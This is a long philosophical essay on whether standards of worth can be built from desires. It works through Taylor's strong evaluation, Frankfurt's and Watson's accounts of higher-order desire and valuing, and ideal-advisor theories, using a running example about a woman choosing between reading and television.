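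The same gap exists for secular standards. People might be unable to do without strong evaluation even if nothing is worthwhile independently of what they want. The argument about identity is a transcendental argument, which begins with some feature of human experience and works back to what that experience requires. Taylor himself acknowledged this gap in a 1979 paper that Burleigh quotes, writing that such arguments leave "an ultimate ontological question they cannot foreclose", meaning a question about what really exists.

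In *Sources of the Self*, Charles Taylor tries to use the best account principle to argue from how people describe their lives to what is real. The best account that people can give of their lives uses words like "spiteful" and "courageous" and treats them as describing something. He argues that people therefore have no good grounds for doubting that there is something to describe.

Whether that works depends partly on whether people can live by an account that they don't take literally. Farmers plan their day by the sunrise, though they know that the sun doesn't really rise, and the earth's turning explains why this works. Perhaps someone could explain strong evaluation in a similar way, and people could carry on calling things spiteful. Taylor could reply that the cases differ. A farmer gets up at the same time whatever he believes about the earth, but Helen may find it harder to resist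 arranging her colleague's public mistake once she believes that spite seems bad to her only because of how her parents brought her up. That may be so, though people probably differ, but it would show only that the explanation was unwelcome, since a false belief can be useful and people can be worse off for losing it.

### Standards that earlier people made

One explanation of this kind is that evaluative frameworks may have come from what earlier people wanted, which would fit nearly everything Taylor says about choice. On this account, people over many generations praised what served their purposes, blamed what got in the way, and taught their children words for both. Hume explains the ban on theft in roughly this way.

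People made money, but each of them finds it already there. Nobody can make a ten-pound note worthless by deciding that it is, and a shopper who thinks it will buy nothing is wrong. She didn't invent the question of how to pay for things, either. Yet the note has value only because people want it, and they want it mainly because other people do.

If standards of worth are like this, the student can't cancel his mother's claim, because he didn't make it. The toe-wiggler makes no sense because nobody taught us to value anything like that. People who want to choose their own lives inherit a sense of which choices are serious. Helen inherited her question about how to spend an evening, and anyone who had inherited nothing might well be in a crisis. All five of Taylor's premises could then be true even though the standards depended on desire.

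Taylor could reply by imagining that everyone, not just one person, stopped wanting something. If everyone stopped accepting banknotes, they would be worth nothing. But we think that if everyone stopped caring about drowning children, the children would be just as worth saving. Anyone who traces standards to past desires has to explain why people think of the two cases differently. One possible explanation is that earlier people had a motive for teaching their children that some standards don't depend on what anyone wants, since a child who thought otherwise would make exceptions for himself. They had no such motive with money. If that is right, the standards would seem independent of desire whether or not they were. But this is a guess about history and would need evidence.

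Such a history would remove one reason for thinking that the standards are independent of desire, namely that nothing else could explain why each person finds them already there. It would not show that Helen's standards are mistaken.

### Realism with and without moral sources

Taylor's later work makes it harder for him to dismiss explanations of this kind. In the 2011 essay, as Meijer describes it, he discusses the premodern belief in a Great Chain of Being, an order in which things had meaning whether or not human beings existed. Few people now believe in it. Taylor argues that this doesn't mean they project meanings arbitrarily onto the world, because strong evaluations are supposed to track some reality. But he adds that explanations of why people experience these meanings bear on whether the meanings are valid. If so, it matters whether past desires explain Helen's standards. If they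 explain them completely, she has no reason left to think she is responding to something independent of desire.

Taylor is tentative about what reality strong evaluations might describe. Meijer reports that in a 2003 paper Taylor found a lack of fit between people's experience of strong evaluation and the scientific picture of nature since Galileo, which has no place for higher and lower. In *Retrieving Realism* (2015), written with Hubert Dreyfus, he asks whether one could reconcile a meaningless physical nature with a cosmos that has a meaning and gives human beings a privileged place, which he calls an "unpromising strategy". He has argued that people who make strong evaluations are claiming that something is true, and has said something about what might have to exist for those claims to be true. He has not shown that it exists, and people can claim to describe a reality that does not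 exist, as astrologers do.

Laitinen thinks Taylor should claim less. Taylor distinguishes life goods, such as courage, humility and justice, from *constitutive goods*, which make the life goods good. As Burleigh explains, these three life goods might all be good as ways of realising human dignity. Taylor calls a constitutive good a *moral source* when people turn to it for the strength to act well, for instance in prayer or contemplation. In his 2008 book *Strong Evaluation Without Moral Sources*, Laitinen keeps the life goods and drops the constitutive goods and moral sources.

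Laitinen's main argument goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Either the supposed source of value makes justice good, or it favours justice because justice is already good. If the source makes justice good, a different source could have made injustice good instead, and the goodness of justice looks arbitrary. If justice is already good, the source doesn't explain why it is good. Laitinen also worries about motives. Someone who looks after animals because he is convinced that God is the source of their importance seems to act from his relation to God and not for the sake of the animals. Laitinen himself thinks that some features of things are irreducibly evaluative, and that only other features of the same kind can explain them. For example, a donation may be good partly because the donor gave it freely, but he thinks there is no further question about where the value of freedom comes from.

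Burleigh thinks this is a caricature. He argues that Taylor introduces constitutive goods because people need to see how their standards fit together, not because he wants an outside guarantee for them. On this reading the *Euthyphro* question loses much of its force, since human dignity doesn't decree that courage is good. But then a constitutive good looks like a more general life good, and Laitinen could accept it without calling it a source.

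Laitinen's version avoids most of Williams's criticism. He can hold that reading is better than television without holding that anything is infinitely valuable. But he still has to say why anyone should believe in values that don't depend on desire and that nobody can explain in other terms. If he answers that people already find themselves responding to such values, an opponent can reply that earlier generations, for their own purposes, taught them to respond that way.

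## Ranking desires by other desires

If earlier generations could make standards out of what they wanted, perhaps one person can too. Helen wants to watch television, but she wishes she didn't want to. Her wish seems suited to judging her desire for television because it is about that desire, but it is still only something she wants. If her ranking of reading above television consisted only of such a wish, she would have built a standard of worth entirely from her own desires.

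Harry Frankfurt set out the idea of desires about desires in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*.

### Three addicts

A *first-order desire* is a desire to do or not do something. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so that a person can want something without knowing it, or want to do something she would rather die than do. He calls a desire someone's *will* only if it moves her all the way to action, or would do so when she acts. Helen may want to read every evening, and even firmly intend to, but on seven evenings in ten her will is to watch television.

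Someone with a second-order desire may want to have a desire without wanting it to move him to act. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. Someone has a *second-order volition* when he wants a particular desire to be his will, like a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. Unlike the doctor, this man must already have the desire. Helen has a second-order volition if she wants her desire to read to win tonight.

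Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings have the same physical cause and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. Frankfurt thinks that because this addict has taken sides, he can truly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, although in a literal sense both desires are his. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and may be clever at getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would try to renew it.

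For Frankfurt, only beings with second-order volitions are persons, and they have free will when they are free to have the will they want. The unwilling addict doesn't have free will, because his craving makes him take the drug no matter which desire he wants to act on. The willing addict doesn't have it either, but he takes the drug of his own free will because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

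Frankfurt says in a note that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them capriciously, so he was not offering a theory of worth. *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (Sayre-McCord and Smith 2014) reports that he later denied that his account could explain what it is to value something. Other philosophers thought it could. On the simplest version of their view, which David Lewis adopted, to value something is to desire to desire it.

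The proposal is attractive because it explains how Helen can be at odds with her own actual preference, and it does so using only further desires. Taylor objected that a second-order desire may itself be only a weak evaluation. The proposal also faces a difficulty that matters even to someone with no interest in strong evaluation.

### The regress

Suppose Helen wants to act on her desire to read rather than her desire to watch television. But she also wants to be as easy-going as her flatmate, who watches whatever is on and never feels bad about it, so she wants to act on her desire to watch television too. These two second-order desires conflict, and their conflict is no easier to settle than the one between reading and watching television.

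Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that this difficulty is general. Second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict adds more contenders without giving any of them a special place. He asked whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires. An addict might notice that he wishes both to be rid of his craving and to keep it, and not care which wish prevails. He could have a third-order desire that favors one of these wishes, but he might not care about that desire either.

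If a desire has authority only when a higher-order desire backs it, the series of desires never ends. If some desire has authority without any backing, we need to know why Helen's first-order desire for television doesn't have it too. And if the authority comes from something other than a desire, she hasn't built her standard from desire alone. Frankfurt saw the danger of an endless series, and wrote that it has no theoretical limit and that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" keeps a person from extending it.

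### Places to stop

In 1971 Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying *decisively* with one of his first-order desires. Suppose the man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate has no reservations about wanting this. If someone asks whether he wants to want it, Frankfurt thinks he can properly reply that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders.

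Watson called this arbitrary, because being decisive seems to mean only that one refuses to consider any higher-order desires. Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that a person can't simply decide that no questions remain about a desire. If he hasn't thought enough about it, or if it is suspect, a discerning observer will still have questions, and "no amount of mere 'decisiveness' will make them go away". Piper adds that lacking the stamina to examine a desire doesn't give it authority.

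If the unwilling addict wonders which side he is on, he may settle the question simply by taking a side. But Helen wants to know whether reading is the better way to spend an evening, and she can't find that out by deciding to stop asking. So Piper's objection is stronger against treating decisiveness as a source of standards than against using it to explain which desires are a person's own, which was Frankfurt's subject.

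In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared a person who stops at some level of desire with someone who stops checking a sum because he is confident that another check would give the same result. That is a better reason for stopping than fatigue. But a sum has an answer whether or not anyone is confident of it. If Helen's standard consists of her desires, she can be confident only that she would go on approving at each higher level. That is a prediction about her, and there is no result that she could have got wrong in the way one gets a sum wrong.

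Frankfurt later also required that the person be *satisfied* with her higher-order desire, which Sayre-McCord and Smith explain as her having no still higher-order aversion to it. This stops the regress, because the absence of an aversion is not another desire in need of backing. But people can be satisfied for bad reasons. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like the lives it gives them, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. Presumably they would also be satisfied with those volitions.

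At nineteen, Helen was satisfied with her low opinion of reading. If being satisfied with a standard makes it correct, she wasn't wrong then, and she has since replaced her standard rather than corrected it. Someone who thinks people make their own standards may accept this, but he would have to tell Helen that she is wrong to regard her earlier opinion as a mistake.

In his later work Frankfurt wrote less about orders of desire and more about caring and love. According to the article *Harry Frankfurt*, he held that when a person starts to care about something, it becomes important to her even if it wasn't before. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004) he applied this to his own children, arguing that they were precious to him because he loved them and that his love did not come from noticing their value.

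This is plausible about children. A father who compared his daughter's merits with those of other girls before loving her would seem to have misunderstood what it is to love her. But it explains only why she is important *to him*, and a man who cared above all about wiggling his toes in mud could explain its importance to him in the same way. Frankfurt would accept this, since he didn't think love had to depend on a prior judgement of worth. He also thought that people can't help loving some of the things they love. That alone doesn't give the series of desires a natural end, since an addict can't help wanting his drug either. Frankfurt distinguished the lover from the addict by saying that the lover doesn't want to be able to stop. But that is another desire about a desire, and the willing addict has it too.

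The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed that the higher-order attitude should be a policy instead of a desire. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his view, a desire is a person's own when she has a policy of treating it as giving her a reason. Helen might adopt a policy of counting her desire to read, but not her wish to see the next episode, as a reason when she plans her evenings. A policy represents her better than a passing desire does because it commits her to certain ways of thinking and acting and helps her organise her life over time.

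It also solves a problem that none of the other proposals handles very well. Sometimes a person has too many options that seem valuable and no reason to choose one over the others. If Helen can see no reason to prefer reading to learning the piano, she can adopt a policy in favour of one and stick to it without having to think the other was worse.

Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone could have such a policy about a desire while believing that the desire gives her no reason at all. If she could, they doubt that merely treating it *as if* it gave her a reason would make the desire her own in any important sense. If she couldn't, having the policy seems to amount to judging that the desire gives her a reason, and Bratman meant to do without such judgements. This dilemma is less damaging when a policy only breaks a tie. But Helen adopted her policy about television because she thinks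 reading is better, so the policy can't be what makes reading better.

Sayre-McCord and Smith also doubt that approving of a desire is what makes it one's own. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink not to move her, even though that desire is central to who she is and she could not honestly disown it. They suggest that a person's own desires are the ones that stay stable under experience, information and reflection, unlike the enthusiasms of a college student who comes home every couple of months with new ideals, first as a vegetarian socialist and a few visits later as a meat-eating libertarian. But they add that stability has no normative significance by itself, since it can result from careful thought or from childhood trauma. On this view, Helen could identify every desire that was truly hers and still not know which were worth having.

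### Watson on valuing

Watson proposes that valuing something is a different kind of state from desiring it, not a higher-order desire. He takes the contrast from Plato and explains it using decision theory. Suppose Helen gives each possible outcome of an evening a number for how good it would be, then works out what to do from these numbers and the probabilities. On Hume's view she uses reason only to work out what to do, while on Plato's she also uses it to assign the numbers, and thinking an outcome good already involves wanting it to some extent. Appetites and emotions are separate sources of motivation, which arise regardless of what she thinks is good.

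Watson gives the example of a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She sees no value at all in drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson admits that such cases are probably rare. More often a person values what she wants, but wants it more strongly than she values it, as Helen does with television.

It is hard to say what values are without simply calling them strong or stable desires. Watson suggests that they are the principles and ends a person would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. He admits it is something of a fiction that most people have worked out such a conception, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend.

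He then reverses Frankfurt's order of explanation. People usually begin by asking which action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they want to act on, and they may settle on something they had never wanted. Whatever persuades Helen that reading is better also gives her a reason to want her desire to read to win. Her second-order volition therefore rests on her judgement that reading is better, as does any authority it has.

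This seems right about Helen, and it explains why she doesn't have to appeal to ever higher-order desires. If her flatmate asks why she wants to want to read, she will talk about what reading does for her, not about a third-order desire. She may run out of things to say. Watson has shown that she can answer without appealing to a higher-order desire, but not that her answer will satisfy everybody. He also doesn't claim to have dealt with the citizens of *Brave New World*. He notes in 1982 that the problem of where people's attitudes come from applies equally to his own essay.

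For Watson, valuing something involves thinking it good, so it brings in a standard prior to Helen's second-order desires. He argues that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she gave up all of them at once, she would have no standpoint left and would lose her identity as an agent. This account of standpoints is close to what Taylor says about frameworks.

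Watson can hold this without being a realist. He allows that people value some activities only because they have certain appetites. A good dinner would be worth much less if nobody felt hungry, and many people would think they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced meals. An expressivist could also accept Watson's account and say that thinking something good is a special kind of attitude. So Helen's judgement can come before her second-order desire even if her standard ultimately depends on what people want.

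Watson describes someone brought up to think that divorce is always to be avoided, who still recoils from it after he has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. He feels guilty and may even call divorce wicked, but on Watson's view he doesn't value staying married. By this reasoning, if earlier generations had given Helen only an aversion of this kind, it would not be a value. But they may also have taught her the judgements she now makes on reflection, and her reflecting on them doesn't show that they are true.

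### Certainty, importance and stability

Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, gives a different reason for thinking that evaluative judgements can't just be desires. He argues that such judgements vary in three ways. A person can be more or less certain that something is good, she can think it more or less important, and her confidence can be more or less stable as she learns and reflects. As Ridge (2003) summarises the argument in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, a desire has only two features that could correspond to these, its strength and the stability of that strength over time. The stability of a desire's strength can correspond to the stability of a person's confidence, but then strength has to represent both certainty and importance.

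Suppose Helen is 90 per cent sure that an evening of reading is better than television by 2 points. She is only 20 per cent sure that helping at a night shelter is better than television at all, but if it is, it is better by 9 points. Multiplying her confidence by the points gives a score of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for reading and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for the shelter. If her desires are proportional to these scores, she will want the two equally, and the strength of her desires will not show that she is confident of a small benefit from reading and doubtful of a large one from the shelter. The difference matters because talking to a volunteer could make her 80 per cent sure about the shelter and raise its score to 7.2, while complete certainty could raise the score for reading only to 2.

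This need not be just a difference in stability, even though her desire to help at the shelter is the one that new information could easily change. A person can be very certain of opinions that are not stable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, describe someone who swings between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper she reads, and who is very certain each time.

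A desire to have a desire seems to provide the missing feature because it involves two strengths. Helen might strongly want to have a mild desire to read, and weakly want to have a very strong desire to help at the shelter. The strength of the second-order desire would then represent her certainty, and the strength of the desire she wants to have would represent importance.

In *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Lenman (2003) reports two objections Smith made to this. First, it is arbitrary, since nothing explains why the strengths shouldn't stand for certainty and importance the other way round. Second, it gets motivation wrong. A desire that Helen merely wants to have doesn't yet move her, so her strong second-order desire would always outweigh her weak one, and she would never go to the shelter. But people sometimes act on a faint belief that something matters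 enormously, and are right to.

MacAskill and colleagues add that certainty has a maximum, but it is unclear what it would be to desire something completely. They imagine a demon who will harm your family unless you *desire* always to keep your promises. He doesn't care whether you keep them. You would strongly want to have this desire, without being at all certain that you had reason to keep every promise.

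The demon objection is easier to answer than the others. You want the desire only as a means of protecting your family, so a defender of the formula could count only second-order desires that people have for their own sake. That wouldn't exclude someone who wanted to feel a craving for heroin out of pure curiosity, but Frankfurt's requirement of a second-order volition would, because he doesn't want to act on the craving. These restrictions handle the counterexamples, but they don't supply a maximum or determine which strength stands for certainty.

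Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, replies to Smith without adding any beliefs. He argues that desires vary in a further way, because a person can be more or less ambivalent. Plato's Leontius longs to look at some corpses and is also disgusted by them. On a single scale from wanting to look to wanting not to, he would fall in the middle, like someone who doesn't care. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately, which distinguishes Leontius from the indifferent person. Makins thinks that ambivalence can play the role of doubt. He cites studies of diet, smoking and drug use in which the more ambivalent people were, the less well their attitudes predicted their behaviour. He also thinks that "torn" describes Sartre's student better than "uncertain".

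It probably does describe the student better, but being torn and being in doubt don't always go together. On Makins's account, ambivalence is greater when the conflicting reasons are strong and closely balanced. Someone who has hardly thought about whether insects have rights may have only weak reasons on either side. She would then score low for ambivalence, and so apparently high for certainty, even though she has no idea whether they do. A daughter may also be sure that she ought to move her father into a home and still feel strongly pulled both ways. Makins has shown that desires have more structure than Smith allowed, but that structure doesn't seem to quite match the structure of doubt.

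Lenman and Ridge add beliefs to this account. Like Makins, they defend noncognitivism, which includes expressivism and holds that evaluative judgements are desire-like attitudes. On Lenman's version of desiring to desire, Helen wants to want to read *because* she thinks an improved, perhaps cleverer and better-informed, version of herself would want her to. Her certainty is her confidence about what the improved Helen would want, and importance is how strongly the improved Helen would want it. Lenman also finds a second kind of importance in how strong the desire should be. For example, it may be very important that a person's desire for bodily pleasure is moderate, though the pleasure itself is not so important.

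Lenman also has a new response to the regress. If someone asks why Helen should care what the improved Helen wants, he answers that the improved Helen would want her to care. He calls this holism and thinks the circularity is harmless. It does show that Helen's attitudes support one another, but the snob's attitudes might do the same, since the improved snob would want the actual snob to take his advice about coats.

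MacAskill and colleagues object that Lenman's account leaves out a kind of doubt. Helen can be sure what a cleverer and better-informed Helen would want, and still wonder whether it would be the right thing to do. Ridge had anticipated something like this objection, and replied that the problem concerns only a person's whole conception of the good, not her ordinary judgements, and that it isn't obvious that common sense recognises degrees of certainty about that conception. His reply seems too quick, since Helen might well wonder whether being clever and well informed was enough, or whether a good adviser would also have to be kind.

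Accepting Smith's argument doesn't commit anyone to realism either. Smith thinks that to judge an action desirable is to believe that one would advise oneself to do it if one were free of ignorance and failures of reasoning. That advice depends on what one would want in that condition. So if he is right, Helen's ranking is a belief, but it may be about desires, including some she doesn't yet have.

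## Ranking by what a better-informed self would want

Adding further desires on top of Helen's desire to read did not explain why any of them should count for more than her desire for television. Several philosophers have instead proposed that what is good for her is what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, who feels wretched on a trip abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. If he knew this, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. So there is a sense in which the fluids are good for him and the milk isn't, even though he wants only the milk. The general form of the idea is:

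*x is good for A if and only if A, suitably improved, would want the actual A to want x.*

Railton calls the improved person A+. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) traces the steps that lead to this schema. The simplest view is that whatever a person desires is good for her. But someone may want a drug because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so we imagine her knowing them. She also needs to know about the alternatives, understand what she learns, have experienced the options, and reason properly about means and ends. By then she may be a very different person. An uneducated labourer's improved self may have learned mathematics and come to love difficult proofs, but that doesn't make an evening of proofs good for the labourer. So the last step is to ask what the improved person wants for the labourer, not for himself.

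According to Loeb (1995), theories of this type combine two intuitions. One is that a person's good must be connected with what moves her, or could move her. The other is that her motives improve when she knows the facts.

A realist could also accept the schema, if he thought a well-informed Helen would notice what was already good for her. To ground worth in preferences, a philosopher has to add that x is good *because* A+ would want A to want it.

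### Four ways to improve a person

Richard Brandt's version relies on exposure to facts. Murphy (1999) quotes his 1979 definition, on which a desire is rational if it would survive or arise from "cognitive psychotherapy". In this treatment a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant information, which for Brandt means any information that would affect what she wants, and nobody tells her what to value. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. The professor should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after the treatment, and the desires he would then have settle the matter.

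Railton's A+ is an ideal adviser. She has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind and circumstances, and makes no mistakes about means and ends. She considers what she would want to want if she were in A's place. For example, Lonnie's adviser knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids and takes that into account.

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (2009, first published in 1989) requires less knowledge and more imagination. It holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it, and the ideal condition is imagining it as fully and accurately as possible. Lewis's improved Helen need not know every fact about television, but she must know what it would be like to live with each habit.

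Lewis's paper appeared in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). Michael Smith's contribution explains why one might connect value with desire. People deliberate in order to act, so it would be odd to conclude that an option was desirable and then ask, "so what?" Smith allows that tiredness, illness or despair can stop someone wanting what she thinks desirable, but he counts such cases as failures of rationality. If he is right, what Helen wants at ten at night is poor evidence against her ranking.

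In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith added a requirement of convergence. He thinks that when people say there is a reason to do something, they mean that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. The circumstances can include a person's tastes, so two rational people may order different drinks, provided both would agree that someone who likes beer has a reason to order beer. If fully rational people would not agree, there are no reasons of the kind people have in mind. Smith had already noted in his 1989 paper that an analysis like his could be right about what people mean even if nothing was in fact right or wrong.

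### The detective novel

These differences can change the verdict on how to spend a single evening. Suppose Helen isn't tired, and can either read a detective novel she has just bought or watch an old comedy series she has seen many times. She wants to do both, but her desire to read is slightly stronger.

On Brandt's version, she has to bring every relevant fact to mind, and the murderer's identity is relevant because knowing it would change how much she wants to read the book. After she has thought a few times about who the murderer is, she no longer wants to read it. She already knows the comedy's jokes, so thinking about them doesn't remove her desire to watch it, and Brandt's test ranks the television comedy above the book.

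Helen's ideal adviser also knows who the murderer is and has no wish to read the book herself. But she knows that the actual Helen would spend three happy hours trying to work it out, so she wants Helen to read it, and Railton's test therefore favours reading. Railton makes the general point in a note, where he says that A+ wants no more information for herself, because she already has all of it, but may still want A to seek some.

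Brandt could say that the murderer's name is not the kind of information he meant. He would then need a reason to leave out certain facts other than that they give the wrong answer. Other facts raise the same problem. If Helen dwells on the booklice that live in old paperbacks, she may stop wanting to touch one. A true and vivid thought would then have ended her desire, yet booklice don't seem to make reading a poor way to spend an evening.

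On the seven evenings when Helen is tired, the ideal adviser may foresee her reading the same page four times and going to bed cross, and so want her to watch television. Helen can accept that and still think reading more worthwhile, because the schema concerns only what is good *for* her. Railton explicitly allows that some people may need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. If someone's desires are philistine, he would rather say that they lack aesthetic value than that fulfilling them could never be good for anyone. Constructing Helen's whole ranking from idealised preferences would therefore require doing more than Railton did.

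Railton also argues that a person's good can explain what happens to him. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie drinks his milk and stays listless. Believing that milk was good for him would not have helped Lonnie. The argument is convincing for dehydration, where both men want to feel well and anyone can see which of them does. But if a friend of Helen's gave up reading for television and is perfectly cheerful, we have no similar way to see which of them chose better.

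### An adviser who has lived every life

Helen knows from experience what an evening of reading and an evening of television are like. To compare whole lives, A+ would have to know what it is like to live each one. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that nobody could know this.

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his first-kiss example, in which an adviser tries to find out what each of someone's possible first kisses would be like by experiencing them. After the first few, she can no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone would. The detective novel raises a smaller version of the same problem, since A+ may know that Helen would enjoy the suspense but can no longer feel it herself.

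Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and says they are meant to lift people from their limited perspectives to a bird's-eye one. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati argues that someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating licorice doesn't give a person new tastes. Fully appreciating either life requires a certain character, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she had no character of her own with which to prefer one.

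If the adviser lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, her view of each could depend on the order. If she lived the obtuse life first, she would later remember it as a sympathetic person and probably wince, but if she lived it second, she might remember all her earlier sympathy as a waste of time. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have nothing to compare.

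Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument applies only to theories that require *all* the information. A theorist could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This second reply seems better to me, and it creates little difficulty when Helen is choosing between two familiar kinds of evening. It creates a bigger problem with whole lives, because different things could then be good for two people with the same tastes merely because one of them had a poor imagination.

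Rosati also doubts that people would care what their advisers wanted. Take a man who often points out his friends' faults. His adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them, and once she has it, she will want him to stop. The man himself has no empathy, so he may care no more about what she wants than a chocolate-hater would care that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order pie. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether real people would react this way. Sobel's pineapple example suggests that they sometimes wouldn't, since someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want it may still be glad to hear that he would love it. But pineapple suits the palate he already has, whereas the adviser acquired her empathy while becoming informed.

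Shemmer asks why the adviser should wish A well. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't show that doing so would be good for the neighbour. A+ might likewise want a life of leisure for herself and hard work for A. We could require her to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting things to go well for A, and the schema was meant to define what it is for things to go well for him. Shemmer considers requiring instead that the adviser be able, in principle, to justify her advice to someone whom A has good reason to trust. That rules out spite without mentioning A's good. But then the advice counts because there are reasons for it, not simply because A+ wants A to follow it.

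### The order of learning

A+ may also react to the facts in a way that the facts permit but don't require. Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion and wants his actual self to convert too. Another informed self with the same information might have remained an atheist.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suggests that what a fully informed person would want could depend on the order in which she learned things. In ordinary life, someone makes a friend who loves the Stoics, reads Seneca, moves to another state and ends up with values she would not otherwise have had. The same could happen as a person becomes fully informed. Suppose Helen spends a year in a film studio and a year in a monastery with a good library. If she goes to the studio first, she learns to see how a scene works and later finds the monks' evenings empty. If she goes to the monastery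 first, she gets used to long silent hours with a book and later finds the studio frantic. She ends up with the same information either way, but she ranks television first if she started at the studio and reading first if she started at the monastery.

Railton anticipated the problem in a note and offered two replies. The first is that we often know how a small change in belief would change someone's desires. Lonnie would stop wanting to act on his craving for milk if he learned what milk would do. We might get from A to A+ by a long series of such steps if their order didn't affect the final result, which Railton admits is a big "if". Even ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders. Most of these may well give the same result, but there is a single answer only if all of them do.

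His second reply is that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so if A+ has every true belief, her desires may be fairly definite too. He calls this another big "if". But people's desires also influence what they learn. Someone who wants to be a surgeon, for example, ends up with a surgeon's beliefs. So the correlation could exist even if giving two people the same beliefs would not give them the same desires.

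Smith needs even more agreement, since his account requires all fully rational people to converge, not just all the possible improved Helens. He can point to cases in which people who disagreed about right and wrong came to agree by arguing. But people who argue usually share a good deal to begin with, so these cases don't show whether people who shared much less would also come to agree.

A defender of the schema can do without full agreement. Carlsmith suggests that even if his possible idealised selves disagree about a great deal, there may be things that almost none of them would favour, and doing one of those would be a mistake for him. We could say that one option is better for Helen than another if every improved Helen wants her to prefer it. Suppose there are just two improved Helens, who rank the options as follows:

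| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio first | Television | Reading | Phone |
| Monastery first | Reading | Television | Phone |

Then reading and television are both better for her than scrolling through her phone, and neither is better than the other. That ranking is transitive but incomplete, because it leaves open how reading compares with television, which is where Helen thought she had discovered something. Counting votes wouldn't settle that comparison, because the two Helens would tie unless there were a reason to give one of them more votes.

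### Why improve anybody?

Even if every improved Helen agreed, it would still be unclear why their agreement should matter. *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) addresses this problem with the example of a watch. If Helen wants to know the time, she has reason to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on her watch and a watch with a flat battery is often wrong. But if whatever her watch showed *made* it that time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery, and she would not have this reason to change it. Similarly, giving Helen more information makes sense if her wants help her detect what is good, but if her wants make things good, it is not clear what is wrong with the ones she has.

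Enoch thinks philosophers who ground value in desire start with actual desires because they want a person's good to suit her as she is. When actual desires give the wrong answers, in cases like Lonnie's, he thinks these philosophers make an ad hoc repair by turning to what the person would want if she were better informed. Sobel reports that Enoch doesn't think it is enough for the repaired theory to give the right answers, since other theories could do that too.

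Lewis had a different reason for the repair. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they often try to imagine it more fully, and he wanted his theory to match that practice. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that imagining the thing helps them see whether it is already good. He makes an exception for anyone who openly proposes to *revise* our ideas about value, since they can keep the practice and drop the belief. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so the exception is large.

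Railton also answers that certain facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation make clear fluids good for him. A+'s wants respond to those facts and aren't what makes the fluids good. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might put the chance of some rate of decay in a sample of uranium at one in five, but her estimate doesn't make it one in five. On this account A+ is like an ordinary watch, and it makes sense to improve her. However, the laws of physics determine the chance of decay independently of anyone's estimate, whereas the facts that make fluids good for Lonnie are the ones that would lead A+ to want him to drink them. A different kind of adviser would pick out different facts, so Railton still has to explain why A+ is the right adviser to use.

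Sobel answers that a desire based on false information is not really for its object. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. Sobel compares informing her to carefully testing which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers don't need to know which flavour should win to clean his palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one.

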